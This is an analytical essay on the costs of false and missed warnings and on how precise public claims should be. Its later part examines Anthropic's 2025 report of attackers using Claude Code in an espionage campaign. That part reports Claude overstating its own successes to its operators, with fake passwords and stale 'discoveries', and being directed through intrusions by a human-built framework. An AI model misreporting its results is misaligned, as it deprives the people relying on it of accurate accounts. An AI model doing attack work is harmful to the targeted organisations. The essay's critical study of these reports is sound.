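A company can act on a claim before it is ready to assert it. Suppose that wrongly suspending an account for a few days does 1 unit of harm and leaving an attacker active does 9. The company should suspend the account once it is more than 10% sure, even if it wouldn't name the user in public below 95%. As in Jeffrey's vaccine example, each action has its own threshold because each has different consequences.

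Governments have long accepted that they may need to act on environmental threats before the science is certain. *The precaution controversy* opens with Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. John, in *The Politics of Certainty*, argues that policymakers should sometimes act on claims that scientists haven't established, partly because of how scientists ought to handle inductive risk. If scientists assert only what they are nearly sure of, policymakers who wait for those assertions will often act too late.

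A precaution is weak evidence for the claim behind it. A company that suspends accounts at a 10% chance of guilt may suspend 14 of them while thinking their owners are probably innocent. A journalist who writes that the company "caught" 14 criminals then presents their guilt as close to certain. The company can prevent some of these errors by saying how sure it was when it acted.

John also thinks procedural fairness may give policymakers reason to be very reluctant to act on claims that scientists haven't established. He suggests that limiting precautionary reasoning to significant environmental or public health disasters may address this concern. A suspended customer has a similar complaint, especially if the company won't show its evidence. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys, so cutting off those keys would also have cut off their rightful owners. A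 quick appeal would reduce the harm from such mistakes, so the company could act with less certainty.

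## What false alarms and missed warnings have cost

The hospital example used invented values for the harm done by a false assertion and by silence. Real examples of both kinds of harm exist for tornadoes, contaminated food and earthquakes, and there are now a few for AI.

### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

A common argument for holding back a doubtful warning is that each false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next warning. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect. US tornado warnings are a good way to test for it, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado followed. About three-quarters are false alarms, but this share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place.

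Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used that variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio. But they observed only casualties, not how people responded to warnings. Some kinds of storm might be both harder to forecast and deadlier, which would produce the same pattern.

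In 2015 the sociologist Joseph Trainor and colleagues asked residents how they had responded to tornado warnings. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual ratio didn't predict what its residents thought the ratio was, and people can hardly discount warnings because of false alarms they haven't noticed. Residents also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, one family may think the warning was right and another may think it was a false alarm.

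Later work found less evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were and, contrary to the cry-wolf effect, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

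Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found a less direct link between false alarms and how people respond to warnings. People who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the weather service less, and people who trusted it less were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. Actual errors explained only part of what people believed about the system's accuracy. False alarms probably do some damage, but the surveys don't support a simple rule that each one weakens the response to the next. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, so forecasters don't protect their reputations by withholding warnings.

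An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. The aid recommended salting on nights that stayed above freezing more often for some groups than for others.

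More false alarms in weather warnings moderately reduced trust and compliance in a study of 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

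A probability helps because a mild night makes the advice to "salt the roads" look like a mistake, but not a forecast of "40% chance of freezing". In a similar game, plain recommendations worked better for persuading players to leave things as they were, and probabilities for persuading them to act. Forecasts that gave both had most of the benefit of each. However, these players got feedback after every round, and the probabilities they saw were good. A company that has never published a probability can't expect people to trust its first one as much.

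Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but they then miss more tornadoes. Between 2011 and 2015 the US false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, and the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributes the change to a higher threshold for warning, with no change in skill. If each successful warning covered one tornado, the figures per 100 tornadoes are roughly these:

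| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 75 | 58 |
| Tornadoes without a warning | 25 | 42 |
| False alarms | 203 | 135 |

Forecasters avoided four false alarms for every extra tornado they missed. By the threshold formula, this was worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least a quarter as much harm as a missed tornado. Spending an hour in a basement seems far less harmful than that. But false alarms do more harm if they also weaken people's response to later warnings. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, so the weather service couldn't expect to save lives by improving one while worsening the other.

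Warnings also take up people's time. From 1996 to 2004, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, a little under an hour per resident. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values that time at $2.7 billion a year. Much of that time was spent under warnings that covered whole counties when a storm threatened only a small part of each. In 2007 the weather service began to outline the area in the storm's path instead, so fewer people had to stop what they were doing for a tornado that wouldn't reach them.

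### Tomatoes, cucumbers and the wrong source

A warning can identify a real danger but name the wrong source. In May 2008, people in New Mexico and Texas began falling ill with an unusual type of Salmonella. Investigators asked sick and healthy people what they had eaten. The sick had about 5.6 times the odds of having eaten raw tomatoes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 30. Chance was therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison couldn't easily separate tomatoes from foods that people eat with them.

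The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned consumers in the two states about certain raw red tomatoes on 3 June and extended the warning to the whole country on 7 June. People kept getting sick, and no tested tomato carried the outbreak strain. Investigators then studied groups of customers who had fallen ill after eating at the same restaurants, and used the recipes to trace the illnesses to fresh hot peppers. On 9 July health officials advised people at high risk to avoid jalapeño and serrano peppers. The FDA lifted the tomato warning on 17 July, and on 21 July announced that it had found the strain on a jalapeño at a Texas distributor. It later found the strain at a farm in Mexico.

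The outbreak caused about 1,500 confirmed illnesses, put about 300 people in hospital and may have contributed to two deaths. Florida's tomato growers put their losses at around $100 million, and estimates for the whole industry were about twice that. Peppers were the main source, though investigators never fully ruled out tomatoes as a source early in the outbreak. For five weeks, people who were avoiding tomatoes had no official warning about jalapeños, so the same mistake caused too much alarm about one food and too little about the other.

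Germany's outbreak in 2011 was much deadlier. A rare strain of E. coli infected more than 3,800 people. About 850 of them developed a dangerous kidney complication, and more than 50 people died. On 25 May, after an early comparison of sick and healthy people in Hamburg, federal authorities advised people, especially in northern Germany, not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or leafy salads. The next day, Hamburg's health minister announced that a laboratory had found the dangerous type of E. coli on cucumbers from Spain.

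The laboratory had found toxin-producing E. coli but hadn't yet established whether it was the outbreak strain, and on 31 May further tests showed that it wasn't. By then shops across Europe had stopped buying Spanish vegetables, and Spanish exporters were estimating their losses at €200 million a week. Russia soon banned fresh vegetables from the whole European Union. On 10 June the German authorities withdrew their advice on cucumbers, tomatoes and salads and named the source as sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony. The World Health Organization put the total losses to farmers and industry at $1.3 billion. Some of these losses would have happened without the mention of Spain, since Germans had already heard that they should avoid salad.

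The best argument against naming Spain when Hamburg did is that officials had already told people in the affected region not to eat any raw cucumbers, so naming the country gave them little extra protection. Without that advice, five days of silence at the height of the outbreak could have led to deaths if Spanish cucumbers had been the source. The minister could have announced that cucumbers from Spain carried a dangerous germ and that tests to compare it with the outbreak strain would take a few more days. Many shoppers would still have avoided Spanish cucumbers, with good reason, but there would have been less to correct later.

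In both outbreaks, investigators first relied on what patients remembered. People remember a sliced tomato better than the chopped pepper in a salsa, and only three of 12 patients in the first German interviews mentioned sprouts. Investigators got better answers when they asked restaurants what had gone into each dish. In a study of one German restaurant, every diner who fell ill had been served a dish with sprouts.

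### L'Aquila

Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a government commission on major risks met there on 31 March 2009. A local technician had been predicting a large earthquake from radon gas measurements, and Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, wanted to calm people. He described the meeting as a media operation in a phone call that investigators recorded. The commission's scientists thought a large earthquake was unlikely but agreed that nobody could rule one out.

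Residents heard a more comforting message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he said that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were discharging energy. When the interviewer suggested that everyone could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. The physics was also wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about as much energy as 2,800 magnitude 4 earthquakes, so a few months of small tremors could not have discharged that much energy.

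A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in the area had a habit of leaving the house after a strong tremor and spending the night in a car or a square. Two noticeable tremors shook the city in the hours before the earthquake, but some of the bereaved testified that their relatives had stayed indoors that night because of what officials had said.

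In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter over the deaths of 29 people and sentenced each to six years in prison. The trial judge found that they had assessed the risk superficially and given the public incomplete and contradictory information. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the judge had not faulted the defendants for failing to predict one. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

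The appeal court treated assessing the risk and informing the public as separate jobs. It judged the experts on their science and held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassurance, which it linked to particular deaths. The courts therefore decided that an official's reassuring statement can legally be a cause of death. They left open how probable an earthquake has to be before officials should warn people, and how to word a small risk. The acquittals didn't mean that residents had been told the truth. The judgments give little guidance to an expert who hears an official misstate the science on television.

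The chance of a large earthquake in any given week was probably well under 1%, even after the tremors began, so evacuating the city would have been hard to justify. But spending a night in the car is much less disruptive than evacuating, and many residents were already willing to do it, so officials only had to avoid discouraging them.

The convictions may have made officials more willing to issue warnings. In January 2013, three months after the trial, Civil Protection passed on a warning that another shock might follow a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany. Thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors, and no large earthquake came.

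### The 80% ransomware claim

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, a research programme at the MIT Sloan School of Management published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written with staff of the security company Safe Security. Its subtitle included the phrase "80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and the exact figure was 80.83% of about 2,800 attacks from 2023 and 2024.

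Some of the trade press accepted the figure uncritically. In September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, called it "staggering", wrote that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks, and said the statistic "isn't theoretical". Specialists began to criticize the paper publicly in late October. The researcher Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous". Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that the paper cited US government advisories as evidence although none of them mentioned AI. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October.

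The paper's main fault was that it attributed attacks to AI if the group behind them used AI, and critics couldn't tell how the researchers had decided which groups did. Under this method, a gang that carried out 100 attacks and used a chatbot once, to correct the spelling in a ransom note, would add 100 to the count, even if AI did nothing useful in any of them. Marcus Hutchins, another prominent critic, had tracked many of the named groups professionally and disputed that they used AI. The two decimal places made matters worse by suggesting a precise measurement of something the researchers had no clear way to observe.

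No one has measured the harm the claim did. A security manager who believed it might have bought tools against AI-driven attacks before fixing stolen passwords or missing backups. As with the tomatoes, blaming the wrong source can draw attention from the right one. Critics also suspected that the claim was marketing, because Safe Security sells cyber-risk products. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported that other experts thought such publications undermine confidence in cybersecurity research generally. MIT Sloan gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, and TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* described the school as having been "forced to withdraw" the paper. By then, the number had circulated for more than six months.

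### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the world's websites. In August 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find two flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP's maintainers prepared a fix in private, and large web hosts received it early, but details leaked the day before the planned release on 21 October.

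The US National Security Agency told organisations to patch vulnerable systems immediately or take them offline. French officials closed local government sites, including one for the Paris police, and the Netherlands took down its national digital identity service, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Belgium's foreign ministry went offline although the country had recorded no attacks. Wikipedia's operators shut down many supporting services until they could patch them. In Japan, the prime minister advised firms that couldn't patch quickly to consider closing their sites, and an airline, several financial groups and a brewer suspended some services, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *全球多国网站，紧急“下线”* (2026).

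The network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected and that his agency had planned for much faster attackers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

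On 23 October Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws. It retracted the link two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. The summary attached to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) nevertheless states as fact that attackers used the flaws in what appears to be the same break-in.

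By 26 October, one researcher had recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers set up to be easy targets, but there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Three days later, the security company Dream reported that a suspected Chinese group had used one of the flaws, with a second weakness, to break into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation, according to Greig (2026), *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. It was accurate to say on 26 October that there were no known reports, but readers who took this to mean that there had been no break-ins were wrong.

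Only some of the warnings were false alarms. The warning that the flaws were serious and should be patched right away was correct. Luitjes (2026), a freelance security specialist, agreed with it in *I want my Wednesday back*, but complained about AI security vendors who had told people to patch within 15 minutes or face disaster. The vendors' warning was exaggerated. The forecast of mass break-ins within hours was also wrong, though it was widely shared and reasonable at the time.

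The lack of mass attacks could mean that the warnings worked or that they were never needed. One way to tell is to look at systems whose owners didn't respond to the warnings. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that more than 22.6 million exposed systems were still potentially vulnerable on 30 October, but that attackers had not compromised a single site running WordPress, the popular website software built on PHP. If the rush to patch had been the main thing holding attackers back, they should have compromised many of these systems. The difficulty of the attack probably did more to stop them. The comparison is imperfect, because the big hosts had patched early and attackers may have lost interest once the most valuable targets were safe.

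Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the early distribution of the fix and luck, and admits expecting a wave of mass hacks. Sanabria, a security analyst, also thought defenders had been lucky so far and hoped the hype had at least won them support for urgent patching. Irei (2026) was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the industry had overreacted.

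Closing a site can be the right decision even if no attack follows. Suppose a takeover would do 50 times as much harm as closing for a day. Closing then makes sense if it removes at least a 2% chance of a takeover, and on the night of the leak, when there was no public fix, 2% did not look like a high estimate for many sites. The case for staying closed became much weaker once a site could install the patch, and it was never strong for services that didn't run PHP or weren't reachable from the internet. The Japanese consultant Toshio Nawa thought that executives had kept services down because they feared blame, after watching others apologise for security failures at press conferences. The warning to patch was a success, the closures before the fix were mostly reasonable, and some of the longer closures were probably a waste.

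### Which of these costs apply to AI claims

The false-alarm effect probably carries over least well to the general public. People who shelter from a tornado find out within the hour whether it came, but people who read that criminals used an AI model to attack hospitals may never find out whether it was true. Even with quick feedback, the tornado surveys found only a loose connection between actual and perceived errors, so most readers of misuse reports are unlikely to know how often the reports are wrong. Specialists, who also have to act on the next warning, are better able to judge. Hutchins could compare the ransomware paper with years of his own work, and security teams whose managers order emergency patching every week will notice how often nothing happens.

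A claim about AI that tells people to do something can be as disruptive as any other warning. The PHP warning closed banks' services and government sites within hours. A misuse report with no instructions takes up only most readers' reading time, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for publishing it, but it also prevents less harm. Some warnings about AI are too vague to guide any precaution. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the entire internet. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how the attack would work, how the network would survive or how it would escape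 the police. The danger may still be real, but network defenders can't do much about an attack that nobody has described.

Naming the wrong source may do more harm in AI than it did in food. Spanish growers could prove their innocence with a laboratory test that took days, and the European Union paid them some compensation. But a person or company wrongly accused of an attack usually can't see the logs behind the accusation. A wrong accusation also leads defenders to look for the wrong attacker, just as the tomato warning left people eating the contaminated peppers.

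An announcement that an AI company has "disrupted" an operation can do harm much like that done at L'Aquila. A hospital that was about to reset its passwords may decide it no longer needs to. If the attackers have only moved to another company's model, the hospital would have been safer without the announcement.

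## How much detail to assert

Each detail added to a warning gives people more to act on but also makes the warning more likely to be wrong. In the 2008 Salmonella outbreak, officials correctly warned of the danger but wrongly blamed tomatoes. A warning that "some food" carried Salmonella would have avoided the mistake, but it would have been too vague to act on.

### Putting details in separate statements

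Suppose a company finds that someone used its model to attack a shipping firm. It is 95% sure that the intruder got in. If so, it is 85% sure that the intruder stole customer records. If that is also true, it is 70% sure that the intruder worked for a foreign state, and if all of that is true, 60% sure that the state wanted the records to track military cargo. The probability that the whole story is right is:

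*0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.34*

If the company puts the whole story in one sentence, that sentence is about twice as likely to be false as true. Splitting it into four sentences lets readers stop where the evidence becomes too weak for them, though it doesn't make the cargo theory more probable. The firm's customers mainly need to know about the theft, and the probability of the break-in and the theft together is 0.81. If the cargo theory is wrong, the company can withdraw one sentence and keep the other three.

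Putting strong and weak claims in separate sentences works only if the strong claims don't depend on the weak ones. "The spies who were tracking military cargo also stole customer records" reports the theft but assumes the cargo theory, so a customer who doubts the theory may doubt the theft too.

Some details aren't worth even a small risk. When a company reports a break-in, the date helps its business partners search their own records. The company may be just as certain of the name the intruder gave to a folder of stolen files, but it loses nothing by leaving that out if no reader would act differently after learning it.

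### Levi's rule

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule for how specific a conclusion should be. It applies to a question with *n* rival answers, exactly one of which is true. The investigator rejects every answer whose probability is below *q/n* and concludes that the truth is among the rest. The number *q*, between 0 and 1, represents how much the investigator values detail. With a higher *q*, the investigator rejects more answers and reaches a more specific conclusion.

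Suppose there are four suspects, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and *q* is 0.8. The cutoff is 0.8/4, or 0.20. The rule rejects the last two suspects and leaves "one of the first two", which has a probability of 0.85.

The rule is based on the idea that a conclusion should be both true and informative. In a simple version, a conclusion scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus *q* times the share of possible answers it leaves open. If there are *n* possible answers, keeping one adds its probability to the expected score and subtracts *q/n*, so it is worth keeping only if its probability is at least *q/n*.

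| Conclusion | Probability | Penalty for answers left open | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first suspect | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One of the first two | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| One of the first three | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Because *q* can't be more than 1, true conclusions score at least 0 and false ones score below 0. A dull truth therefore always scores higher than an interesting falsehood. An investigator who cares less about detail might set *q* at 0.3, which lowers the cutoff to 0.075 and leaves three suspects.

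The result depends on how the investigator divides the question. If the fourth "suspect" is really five people with a probability of 0.01 each, there are eight answers and the cutoff falls to 0.10. The third suspect is then no longer ruled out, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

The rule can also lead to reckless conclusions when there are many possible answers. Suppose one of 100 suspects has a probability of 0.10 and the other 99 share the rest equally, at about 0.009 each. With *q* at 1, the cutoff is 0.01, so the rule rejects all 99 and leaves one suspect, who is 90% likely to be innocent. With *q* at 0.9, it keeps all 100. Anyone who uses the rule should check how probable the resulting conclusion is.

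Levi was concerned with truth and information, so his rule doesn't account for who gets hurt. Saying "one of the first two" accuses at least one innocent person. A company that needs to be 95% sure before naming someone should publish neither name.

The rule is more useful when the possible answers aren't people. If the four answers were a stolen password, an unpatched server, a bribed employee and a careless supplier, reporting "a stolen password or an unpatched server" would give other firms two things to check without accusing anyone.

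### Why readers reward precision

Levi's answers are either true or false, but a wrong number can still be close to the right one. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied how people trade accuracy against precision in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). In one example, one person estimates that the United Nations had 140 to 150 members in 1987, and another estimates 50 to 300. Most participants preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one included the true number, 159.

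Yaniv and Foster described this preference with a formula in which a lower score is better:

*score = (distance from the truth to the middle of the range ÷ width of the range) + α × ln(width)*

Here *α* represents how much the reader dislikes vagueness. The narrow estimate scores 1.4 + 2.3*α* and the wide one scores 0.06 + 5.5*α*. Lower scores are better, so the narrow estimate is better when *α* is above about 0.41.

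It is often sensible to prefer a narrow estimate that is nearly right to a very wide one that is right. A caterer who has to feed one delegate from each country would do much better with an estimate of 140 to 150 than with 50 to 300. But this applies only to quantities. A report that blames the wrong country for a cyberattack isn't nearly right, and neither was blaming Spain for an outbreak caused by contaminated sprouts from Lower Saxony.

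Readers prefer precise claims, which gives writers a reason to be more precise than their evidence supports. In a later study, Yaniv and Foster asked people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only about half of the ranges did. A narrow range therefore needs an explanation of its source.

### The November 2025 espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes an operation that later scored 100 in the company's study of banned accounts. Investigators detected the operation in mid-September. They found that a group they labelled GTG-1002 had used the coding agent Claude Code to try to break into organisations and steal information.

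The report combined several claims with very different support. Two Anthropic employees later added some evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads the threat intelligence team, spoke to CyberScoop for *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads the team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to Congress in December, and his testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

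| Claim | Support published in November | What Klein and Graham added |
|---|---|---|
| A group used Claude in a hacking campaign | A description of each phase and a diagram, but no extracts from the logs | The same account, under oath |
| It targeted about 30 organisations | The kinds of target: technology, finance, chemicals and government | That they included foreign governments and global companies |
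| A handful of intrusions succeeded | A statement that investigators had validated them | No exact number |
| A Chinese state-sponsored group did it | No evidence, but "high confidence" in a summary post | Overlaps with earlier groups, choice of targets, working hours |
| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | Speed and volume of requests, patterns of activity, two example timelines | An estimate that the work would have taken about ten people |
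| It was the first attack of its kind | The company's belief about the public record | No further evidence |

Anthropic's strongest claim is that the campaign happened. The claim rests on the company's own logs, and Anthropic said it had notified victims and authorities, who could have exposed a false claim. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) mentions critics who called the report "made up", but most of the criticism was about how much the AI had done and how little evidence the company had shown.

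The intrusions had to be counted carefully because Claude often told its operators that it had succeeded when it hadn't. It sometimes offered passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. Counting the successes in Claude's own records would therefore have given too high a number. Anthropic said that its investigators had validated the successful intrusions, which is the right check, but it gave the number only as "a handful".

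The public evidence for the attribution is uneven. Klein said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they stopped for lunch. These habits suggest office workers in China, but employees of a private Chinese hacking firm would probably keep the same hours. The better evidence for a state sponsor is the overlap with earlier state groups' infrastructure and behaviour, and a target list that Klein thought fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Outsiders can't examine either, and Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

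Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Graham had a simpler explanation, that the attackers probably chose Claude because it was good at coding. Saade's point is some reason to doubt the attribution, but not much, because a state group might also choose a model for its abilities.

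Anthropic described the campaign's sponsor in several ways. The full report attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving a level of confidence. In its summary post, Anthropic added that it had "high confidence" in this attribution, a phrase that describes the quality of the evidence. Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party was the sponsor. Anthropic's next major report on misuse, published on 10 September 2026 according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), described the same campaign as "suspected state-sponsored". This is a weaker claim, but it doesn't show whether the company's assessment had changed.

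Unlike most claims, a "first" claim can become safer with more detail. Anthropic said it believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". An earlier attack would contradict that only if it was documented, it was large, and people did little of the work. "The first AI-assisted attack" would have been false, because, as The Stack pointed out, OpenAI and the security firm Volexity had already reported on suspected Chinese groups using AI in their attacks.

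The claim may well be true with all its qualifiers, but it doesn't help a bank defend its network. Legislators may have found it more useful, since the House held its hearing a month later.

### What the 80–90% counted

The most quoted number in the report was AI's share of the work, 80–90%. Anthropic kept the number but changed what it was a share of. It was a share of "tactical operations" in the full report and of "the campaign" in Anthropic's summary post. In his written testimony, Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken testimony, he applied it to work that had previously required humans.

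"The campaign" and "tactical operations" could cover very different amounts of work. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was building the software framework that directed Claude, and that people had done this. "The campaign" would normally include that work, while "tactical operations" leaves it out.

Claude's share of the work can depend heavily on whether the hours spent building the framework are counted. In an invented example, suppose two people spend six weeks, or 480 hours, building it. Claude then does what would have taken ten people two weeks, or 800 hours, while one operator supervises for 80 hours. Claude's share is 91% without the framework hours and 59% with them.

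The report's two example timelines give different figures again for Claude's share of the work. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Claude accounted for between 86% and 99% of the time in both, but for five of the seven listed steps (71%) in the first and nine of the 11 (82%) in the second.

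Any of these could be a fair measure, but a reader who doesn't know which one Anthropic used can't tell what 80–90% means or compare it with a figure for another attack.

Anthropic said its analysis of the tempo, request volume and activity patterns confirmed the figure. It also argued that the speed proved the model was acting autonomously. Several requests a second show that nobody was typing them by hand, but an ordinary script can send requests that fast, so speed alone doesn't show how many of the decisions were Claude's.

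Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated, which the attackers could have done with standard tools, and how often people had to step in.

Anthropic's summary post gave a more useful figure, an estimate that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. This gives a reader a clearer idea of how the attackers worked, and an investigator could check it by counting those decisions.

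The report was most precise about something very hard to measure and vague about something the company could count. Mike Bell, the founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, tried to fill the gap in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*. He turned "a handful" out of 30 into a success rate of roughly 10–17%, which assumes three to five intrusions. Anthropic could have given the number without naming any victim. Its main findings might have read as follows, with an invented number of intrusions:

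- One group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and we confirmed that it got into four.
- People chose the targets and built the software that ran the attacks. They then made about four to six important decisions in each one, and Claude did most of the remaining work.
- We believe that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. We are withholding some of the evidence for this.

This version drops the percentage and the "first", and it tells a security team more about what happened.

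### The critics and Anthropic's replies

The most practical complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized the paper on AI-driven ransomware, said that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. The Stack reported a similar complaint from a security specialist known as djnn, who said that the report didn't name the attackers' tools or explain who was at risk. Computer scientist Murray (2025) wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, as a result, other organisations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them.

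Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. It didn't want to give them to the public. Graham later said the recipients included other leading AI labs.

This answers the charge that the company had no indicators, but it doesn't address Murray's concern. A chemical manufacturer without such an agreement had only the public report, which gave much more detail about what Claude had done than about how a company could check whether it had been affected. Anthropic published indicators for several cases in the September 2026 report.

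Critics also suspected a commercial motive. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published open-source models, so it had a commercial interest in the argument too.

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount claims that make the product look powerful, such as the 80–90% figure. It is a weaker reason to doubt that attackers misused the product, or that Claude made up some of its results, since neither claim does much to promote the product.

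Other critics doubted that AI could do what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got refusals and hallucinations. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated the question.

Anthropic's 90% figure was Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. A clearer definition of the percentage might have prevented confusion between the two. Most of the attempted break-ins failed, but an attacker who can try 30 organisations at once can tolerate many failures.

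The academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that something like the reported attack had happened. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was probably overstated, but that details such as the hallucinated findings and the low number of successes were credible. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to believe and described the operation as a hybrid, with AI coordinating the attack under human direction. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial and was more worried that AI had largely run them.

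Klein's account was close to Mitrokotsa's. He said that Claude didn't move from listing a target's systems to testing them for weaknesses until a person had reviewed its work. He also said that the attackers still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic hadn't called the operation fully automatic. Much of the dispute was therefore about the word "autonomous", which can mean that an AI system works for hours without help or that it needs no people at all. The evidence supported only the first meaning.

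Later evidence undercuts doubts about whether AI agents could do most of the work in an attack. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a criminal who used AI agents for nearly all of the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic also found that the methods from the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But these findings don't settle how much of the 2025 campaign Claude carried out.

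### The request rate and other errors that spread

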